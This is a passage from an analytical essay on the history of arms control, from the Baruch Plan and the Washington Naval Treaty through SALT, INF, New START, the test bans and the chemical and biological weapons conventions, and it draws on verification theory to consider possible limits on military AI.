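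The INF Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were on mobile launchers that could move at night. American negotiators first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Their colleagues realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and might even visit the Kellogg's factory that made Froot Loops. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

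American engineers solved part of the problem by designing an X-ray scanner for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. The factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. The scanner could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving and learn little else about it.

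Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, uses "demonstrable control" to mean that the inspected state can be sure what the other side is collecting. A human inspector offers little of it. Her hosts can choose her route and confiscate her notes, but they cannot fully control where she looks or find out what she remembers. A fixed camera offers more because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. More powerful monitoring tools can therefore make agreement harder if the inspected state cannot tell what they pick up.

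The Soviet change of mind had less to do with engineering. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, told the Politburo that inspections of forces in Europe would reveal how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to believe that the military was hiding incompetence more than strength, and that inspections might embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman count this as a case where the Soviet leadership came to see the trade-off as mild rather than severe. The episode also fits the view that Gorbachev's politics made the treaty possible, since a different leadership might have sided with Akhromeyev.

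Coe and Vaynman calculate that the races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure covers all the spending in those races, including spending that would have gone ahead under any likely treaty, so the trade-off did not cause all of it. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of the failures to control arms.

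### Which technologies are hardest to check?

Coe and Vaynman explain why checking compliance can defeat an agreement, but say less about which weapons this applies to. Vaynman and Volpe try to fill this gap. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they ask two questions about each one that are more precise than whether it has both.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a state develops it, where the state deploys it and how fast a civilian version could be converted to military use. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

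**Integration** is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is to adopt. The more widespread the technology, the more unrelated military and commercial secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. For each one, they wrote a history and scored the technology high or low on each dimension. Air defence, for example, is easy to distinguish, because civilian radar stations have no missiles attached and do not need military precision. It is also highly integrated, because armies place it beside almost everything they want to protect. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases in total. They then examined whether states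 had tried to limit each technology and what had hindered those efforts.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Best prospects: checking is easy and reveals little else. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements are possible, but states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors. |
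| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible, but often need intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Arms control is most difficult when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology is also highly integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Inspectors must look closely to check compliance, and wherever they look they will find other secrets.

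Nuclear technology shows why both dimensions matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nobody can check from a distance whether a state is keeping a promise not to build them. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When West Germany was considering the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that inspectors might steal nuclear know-how, but they did not expect the inspections to expose their conventional forces. States could therefore tolerate detailed inspections.

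The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons, without success. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would expose sensitive information about American satellites.

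The dead zone is a useful idea, but it rests on only five cases. One of them is motor vehicles, which few governments probably wanted to limit. Biotechnology is a partial exception, because states did agree to ban biological weapons, but they had no effective way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret programme. The superpowers' informal restraint on anti-satellite weapons shows that states can limit an arms race even when a treaty fails.

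Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian AI differ mainly in code that outsiders cannot see and because AI is spreading into almost everything. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to checks on AI. AI is not one of the 29 cases, so Vaynman and Volpe's view is a forecast. The dataset also leaves out components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They excluded these partly to avoid overstating the support for their theory, since states had little reason to limit them and the lack of agreements would prove little.

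States can also partly choose where they stand on either dimension. In their later paper for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. In their 2023 article, they suggest limiting the use of a technology instead of its possession, though other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

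### What the theories leave out

Domestic politics has little place in either theory. Many historians blame American hawks for the failure of Cold War agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how much checking was enough. If inspections had carried no risk, the two countries could have adopted as much inspection as the most suspicious hawk demanded. Their argument accounts for hawks who feared cheating, but not for those who wanted the weapon or thought any treaty with Moscow was a mistake.

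Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, argues more broadly that treating arms control as a mainly technical problem neglects the quality of relations between the leading powers and the basic assumptions about world politics behind each side's view of arms control. The INF Treaty supports her argument, since Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections partly because their view of their own generals had changed. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that each state knows what the other stands to gain from cheating. Vaynman's later account of how uncertainty leads enemies to sign agreements drops this assumption.

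For AI, the model's most important omission may be the money a technology earns in peacetime. The model treats arming as a pure cost, so a deal is worth having because it saves that cost. Coe and Vaynman touch on the problem in a footnote about the 1930s. The great powers could have made limits on armies much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, but they would have given up the benefits of cars and lorries. The model leaves out this kind of loss. If a technology pays for itself in peacetime, restraint may save nothing, leaving no surplus to make a deal worthwhile.

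## What happened when rivals tried to limit the weapons that mattered most?

Most of the evidence on whether rivals will limit a weapon they depend on comes from five attempts to limit atomic bombs, battleships and nuclear missiles. Governments of the time judged who was ahead by these weapons. The most ambitious attempt, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, achieved nothing.

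### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. That March, a panel of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. This was partly a way around the problem of inspection. If countries ran the plants, inspectors would have to show that no material was going missing, but if only the authority could run them, any national plant discovered would itself be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

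The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He added that states that broke the rules should face punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out the controls. He also wanted to keep the veto.

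Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and halt its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after the Americans gave up their last bomb, only they would have known how to make one. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945. President Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. The same month, the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

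In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan failed partly because it required inspection, and Stalin's secretive state had much to fear from foreign surveyors. But better inspection would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and Truman would not give up the American ones first.

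### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval powers had asked much less of one another in 1922. Battleships then had the status that nuclear missiles later acquired, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more of them. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy alone. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty American ships, some of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts too.

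The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let all five signatories keep a battle fleet but limited its size. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed to build none for ten years. Britain gave up its claim to the world's largest navy. Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but got 60, partly because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would accept that. In return, Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific.

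The treaty had no inspectors because spies and newspapers could keep track of large warships. Spies could not detect a slightly overweight ship, but Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty considered such cheating marginal.

Competition soon moved to smaller ships. The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it let each navy build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. Navies raced to build cruisers right up to these limits. Britain and the United States failed to agree on a cruiser limit at Geneva in 1927, but a further treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This shift of competition from a limited weapon to an unlimited one is called displacement.

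The treaty also changed which ships mattered. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which showed how vulnerable battleships had become.

Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London treaty, and in December 1934, after failing to win equality, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Once free of the treaty, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Workers hid the hull behind huge rope screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size. Building the ship in secret was legal by then, but it suggests that battleships had been easy to monitor partly because nobody had tried very hard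 to hide one.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued. Japan kept to the limit for as long as the politicians who had accepted it could control the navy.

### SALT I and the warheads it left free

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The Americans had stopped at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and 656 on submarines, but the Soviets were still building. Their land-based force grew from around 1,000 missiles to around 1,500 during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history from the Atomic Archive.

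President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and the two governments later reduced this to one site. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years at about the number each side already had or was building. That left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 land-based missiles and 740 on submarines, though the agreement let it add more submarine missiles if it retired old ones. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

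The United States could accept fewer missiles because it was about to put more warheads on each one. These warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), separate from the missile to hit different targets. MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. If two enemies have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing. With three warheads per missile, it can target all 1,000 of the enemy's missiles with 334 of its own.

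Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to trace how the Nixon administration came to leave MIRVs out of the agreement. In June 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both sides freeze their launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. One of the main American arguments for MIRVs was that they could swamp Soviet defences, so a ban on defences would remove much of the need for MIRVs.

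Smith's agency also warned that the American lead would not last. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, was big enough to carry eight warheads, so 400 SS-9s could launch 3,200 warheads at America's missile silos. Smith told the National Security Council that a treaty that left some weapons unrestricted would merely "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

A satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so a ban on deploying MIRVs would have needed inspectors to look inside, which Moscow refused to allow. But no military would rely on MIRVs without flight tests, which radar and satellites can observe. A ban on testing could therefore have worked, but only if it came before either side had tested enough to rely on them. That left little time, because the United States began testing in August 1968, had flown seven tests of its land-based version by June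 1969, and finished in the summer of 1970.

Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviets. When Congress pressed for a ban, he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, designed one that Moscow would turn down. In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, with on-site inspection. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and didn't include on-site inspection. The American version would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had almost finished testing while stopping the Soviets from testing theirs, and the Soviet version would have let Moscow catch up.

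The United States demanded inspection largely as a pretext to protect a weapon it wanted for its own sake. Kissinger's scientific advisers and a committee under the former diplomat John McCloy told the White House that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. A paper in the National Security Archive records the advisory committee's complaint that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban without also demanding on-site inspection. Nixon said at a June 1969 meeting that inspection "should be raised, and if you give it away get something for it", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

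It is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have agreed to ban MIRVs. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret State Department memorandum in favour of a ban, Spiers (1970) warned that Moscow might refuse an agreement that kept it behind the United States. A member of the American delegation later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that senior Soviet officials believed their government would nonetheless have accepted a test ban. But these officials were speaking after the event, and the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs in the first round of talks.

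The administration also had serious reasons not to ban MIRVs. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, explains that MIRVs were the only US strategic programme under way. Congress was hostile to defence spending, and the Soviets were building 200 to 300 missiles a year. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), by the analyst Michael Krepon, quotes Melvin Laird, defence secretary at the time of the talks, calling MIRVs "the only feasible option available". Kissinger's aide William Hyland thought the refusal to ban them was the key decision of SALT I and a bad one for American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a ban and sharp limits on missile defence through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

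Kissinger assured the Senate in June 1972 that America's lead in warheads, which his deputy put at about 5,900 to 3,700, would last for the life of the agreement. But within a year, American intelligence saw the Soviets moving towards MIRVs. Kissinger gave Nixon three options in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Nixon approved a plan under which the United States would keep MIRVs on 350 land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union would keep its larger number of missiles but have no MIRVs on land. But Kissinger suspected that the best he could get was equal numbers on the lighter missiles.

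The Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974, and Kieninger reports that they then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Vladivostok that November to let each side put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. The two countries added 12,000 warheads between them in the decade after SALT I, according to the Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. Kissinger told reporters after Vladivostok that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon does not believe Kissinger failed to foresee those implications, and Smith's warnings in 1969 support Krepon's view.

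### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished weapons instead of capping them. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in western Europe. NATO responded by stationing American missiles there, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

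Perkovich, in *No Losers*, cites the American proposal as an example of hawkish administrations appearing to pursue arms control so that Congress will pay for new weapons. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, persuaded President Reagan to propose zero missiles in 1981, and six years later Mikhail Gorbachev surprised Washington by accepting. A later government can therefore accept a proposal that its predecessor was expected to refuse. This did not happen with Nixon's offer on MIRVs, because both sides had thousands of them by the time a more willing Soviet leader came to power.

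These missiles frightened people across Europe, but neither superpower's survival depended on them. Each could still hit the same targets with long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. The treaty also did not limit missiles of the same range launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and monitored a factory gate in each country, but the treaty allowed inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. Perkovich treats the violation as established but thinks Moscow may have had a concern worth addressing, that the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. Meanwhile China, which had never joined the treaty, was building large numbers of missiles in the forbidden range. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

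### START and New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, finally limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Inspectors could visit missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970 Spiers had thought inspections of that kind almost certainly impossible to negotiate.

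START II, signed in 1993, would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles, more than twenty years after Smith proposed never building them. It did not enter into force. Russia had made its approval conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from that treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. It has since put MIRVs on new land-based missiles.

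New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It permitted up to eighteen inspections a year. At a missile base, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. The treaty left out warheads in storage, short-range nuclear weapons and missile defences, and it did not bind China.

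The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but without inspections each government would have been less sure of the other's warhead numbers than before.

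### What separated the successes from the failures?

The table treats the MIRV ban separately from SALT I, since one failed while the other succeeded in the same talks.

| Weapon | Were the rivals roughly level? | Could they count it? | What could they still build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 (failed) | No, the United States had a monopoly | Only with inspectors | Everything |
| Battleships, 1922 | Britain and the United States were; Japan accepted less | Yes, with spies and newspapers | Cruisers and submarines |
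| Missile launchers and defences, 1972 | Nearly | Yes, by satellite | More warheads per missile, bombers |
| MIRVs, 1969–71 (failed) | No, the United States led | Tests, yes; deployed warheads, only with inspectors | Everything |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No, the Soviet Union had more | Only with inspectors | The same missiles at sea and in the air |
| Long-range warheads, 1991–2026 | Yes | With satellites and inspectors | Short-range weapons, stored warheads |

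Rough parity helps, but Japan accepted less than equality in 1922, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. The leader's expectations about its lead seem to matter more. Hughes offered to scrap American battleships that Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for, so the American lead existed mostly on paper. Nixon and Kissinger had a working weapon and expected to stay ahead. If they had believed Smith's forecast, a ban would have looked attractive. A lead can therefore be a reason to refuse a limit or to seek one quickly, depending on how long the leader thinks it will last.

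Mutual vulnerability gave both superpowers a reason to stop adding weapons. In a 1967 letter that Perkovich quotes, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if both sides built missile defences and then more missiles to defeat them, they would bear "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Kissinger told senators in a briefing that additional nuclear power no longer brought equivalent political strength, yet in the same briefing he promised them an American advantage. Even leaders who accept that nobody can win a nuclear war may want to be ahead in case the other side disagrees.

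Cost could help or hinder limits. Japan, Britain and the United States all wanted relief from the expense of building battleships. MIRVs, however, were cheap, because they multiplied warheads without requiring new missiles. Treaties can also lead to new spending, since governments often win their military's support by funding other weapons. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained in 1972 that the administration was using SALT "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures".

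Visibility explains a good deal about which weapons the treaties covered. They limited ships and silos first, and warheads only once there were inspectors to check them. But the MIRV case counts against the view that verification is the main obstacle, because Nixon's advisers told him he could verify a ban on MIRV tests and he still did not want one.

None of the weapons that rivals did limit was plainly obsolete when they signed. In 1922 most admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war. Missile defence comes closest to being an exception, because it did not yet work well. The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. But Laird and his deputy still had hopes for the technology, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that they accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep the right to test it.

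The failed attempts have more in common than the successful ones. In both 1946 and 1969, one side had a new weapon that the other lacked, and a ban would have required either the leader to give up its advantage or the follower to accept permanent inferiority. The successful treaties mostly capped weapons that both sides had in large numbers. When they abolished a class of weapon, as the INF Treaty did, both sides had substitutes.

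### Did the treaties constrain anything important?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the historical record should deter democracies from such treaties. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did nothing. In their view, the Soviet Union and later Russia had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. They add that a state that cheats learns more about a forbidden weapon than one that has stopped working on it. They expect China to break an AI agreement too.

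There is plenty of evidence of cheating. Besides the INF breach, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. But American satellites found it while it was still under construction, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and tore it down. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a worse violation, but the treaty it broke had no effective checks. Germany violated the Versailles limits, which the victors had imposed and then lost the will to enforce. Perkovich also notes that while Russia has tended to cheat, the United States has tended to withdraw, as it did from the ABM Treaty when Russia was complying. Both habits give a rival reason to worry that a limit won't last.

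Displacement is a stronger objection than cheating because it requires no violation. Spiers's memorandum allows a rough measure of it, since it forecast what each side would build without an agreement. It projected that the Soviet Union would have up to 4,600 missile warheads by the end of the 1970s. By most estimates the Soviets had more than that in 1980, despite SALT I's limits on launchers, so the agreement did not keep warheads below the level American officials had feared. It may still have prevented a larger build-up, since without it the Soviets could have had more missiles to fit with MIRVs.

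The same forecast is evidence that agreement did restrain missile defence. Spiers expected the Soviets to have up to 2,100 interceptor launchers by the end of the decade and the United States to have 879. Under the ABM Treaty, the Soviets had no more than 100, around Moscow, and the Americans had none in service after 1976. Such forecasts tend to run high, and missile defence was expensive and unreliable, so the treaty does not account for the whole difference. Still, both governments had been building these systems and had powerful officials who wanted many more.

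Treaties account for only part of the fall in nuclear stockpiles since the Cold War, which advocates of arms control often cite. Perkovich gives peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each today. But the American stockpile peaked in 1967, before SALT began, and both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in the early 1990s without a treaty. The largest reductions also came after the Cold War had ended, as Gray's paradox would predict. New START fits the paradox less well, because both sides stayed within its limits for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

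All these limits proved temporary. The Washington treaty lasted about fourteen years, the ABM Treaty thirty, the INF Treaty thirty-one and New START fifteen. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of several arms and environmental treaties, including the Washington and ABM treaties and START. None set out conditions under which the signatories would agree that the danger had passed and end the treaty. The terms mostly covered how a state could withdraw before then. Japan used such terms to leave the naval treaty, and the United States used them to leave the ABM and INF treaties.

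## What happened when only some weapons, uses or countries were covered?

Many arms agreements restricted something smaller than the main weapons of an arms race, such as battleships or nuclear missiles. Some covered only one way of testing a bomb or one kind of laser, and others bound some countries but not their rivals. Governments give up less under these partial limits than under a cap on their main weapons, which might make partial limits easier to agree on and longer-lasting. Some have held for decades, but others collapsed within a year of war breaking out.

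### The test ban that moved testing underground

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, and traces turned up in milk and children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all tests in 1958. Other countries could easily detect an explosion in the air, but seismometer readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

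By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States was asking for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work, so agreeing on five would not have settled the dispute. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. Inspections could also be used for spying as well as for checking compliance.

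American opponents of a full ban could also point out that a country might cheat by exploding a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, which would shake the surrounding rock much less. Daley notes that the effect was real, but that its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out.

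The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

By the usual count, the United States had carried out about 300 tests by the end of 1962 and the Soviet Union about 220. From 1963 on, the United States carried out about 730 more before stopping in 1992, and the Soviet Union about 490 more before stopping in 1990. Almost all of these later tests were underground. The two countries' combined average rose from roughly 30 tests a year to roughly 40. The earlier average includes a rush of testing before the treaty, with about 175 tests in 1962 alone, more than twice as many as in any later year.

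This is a clear case of displacement. The weapons laboratories kept testing underground, and used those tests to develop the small warheads that later went into MIRVs. Moving underground was also easier for the Americans, who had been testing there for years, than for the Soviets, who had done so only twice.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and none of them has done so since. France and China did not sign, and continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty largely ended the fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. It may also have made a full ban harder to get by removing the danger that had alarmed the public. States did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

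### The Hague rules

At conferences in The Hague in 1899 and 1907, governments tried to regulate several inventions before anyone knew how armies would use them. In 1899 they promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread suffocating gas. At the Second Battle of Ypres, in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre consider the attack technically allowable because the Germans fired no projectile. Lawyers can dispute that, since another Hague rule forbade poison.

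The loophole probably mattered less than it seems. Both sides were soon firing gas in shells, which the 1899 declaration did forbid, so a better-worded ban might have failed too. Once one army had used gas and the other had retaliated, neither had much reason to care how the ban was worded.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poison gas no matter how an army delivered it. But Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if another country broke the protocol, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. The protocol also let them go on making and storing gas.

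The rules on bombing did not last as long. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but only for five years, partly because an American delegate argued that accurate bombing might one day shorten wars. By 1907 airships looked useful, and Germany, France and Russia declined to renew the ban. That left only the rule against bombing "undefended" cities, which meant little once bombers could get past almost any city's defences.

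The rules for submarines came from an older law of war at sea. A warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, but it had to give warning and make sure the crew was safe before sinking it. The rule suited large surface ships, which had room for prisoners. A submarine had little room, and once it surfaced, even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it. Germany tried at first to follow the rule in the First World War. Britain then put guns on merchant ships and disguised warships as merchant ships, which made surfacing more dangerous. In February 1917 Germany abandoned the rule altogether.

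Governments wrote the same rule into treaties again in 1930 and 1936. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without warning.

The submarine rule was clear, but a captain who followed it risked losing his boat. CNAS suggests that states might have done better to ban submarines and bombers outright, since militaries tend to stretch a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances. Britain did propose abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference, but France refused because they were a weaker navy's cheapest answer to a large battle fleet. Both the proposed ban and the more complicated rule failed because submarines were too useful.

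In 1899, governments agreed not to use bullets that expand inside the body, and most armies still keep to this. Many police forces do use them, because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. Armies lose little by obeying the ban, because ordinary bullets also stop enemy soldiers.

### Germs, gas and lasers

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Such weapons act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, and they offered poorer countries a cheap way to threaten richer ones. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to lose by giving them up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a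 veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, but expanded its own programme soon after signing, under the cover of a civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

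Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders shared that belief, inspections might have reassured them. But a state guarding only against American cheating would hardly have needed such a large programme, so the Soviet military probably wanted the weapons whether or not the Americans were cheating.

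Governments negotiated an inspection system for the convention from 1995 to 2001, but the talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft. Daley blames disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defences against germs. These disputes were harder to settle because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, took the opposite approach. Its members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, and industry associations helped design these visits to protect trade secrets. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Most had belonged to Russia and the United States, which had agreed to large cuts in 1990, as the Cold War ended.

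The inspectors have been much better at checking what states declare than at finding what they hide. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. In 2018 someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has.

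Governments agreed a protocol in 1995 banning blinding lasers, when armies were close to fielding them. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the US Army was developing another until it cancelled the project that year. The protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre think this wording has worked because it describes what a weapon is for. Nobody in 1995 needed to predict how powerful or compact lasers would become, whereas the delegates of 1899 had guessed wrong about how armies would deliver gas.

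The wording of the ban on blinding lasers also lets armies use lasers to guide bombs and measure distances, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. A dishonest government could therefore describe a blinding weapon as a range-finder. No army appears to have tried this on any scale, perhaps because few want to. CNAS notes that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one, but the ban has held anyway.

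### Letting five states keep the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers might grow enormously within ten years. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build the bomb. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) attribute part of this gap to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits who may hold nuclear weapons.

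The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed that nuclear powers should not give nuclear weapons to other countries. Other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these governments could build a bomb within a decade, so their objections mattered a great deal. From the second half of 1967, Washington and Moscow revised the draft to win over the objectors.

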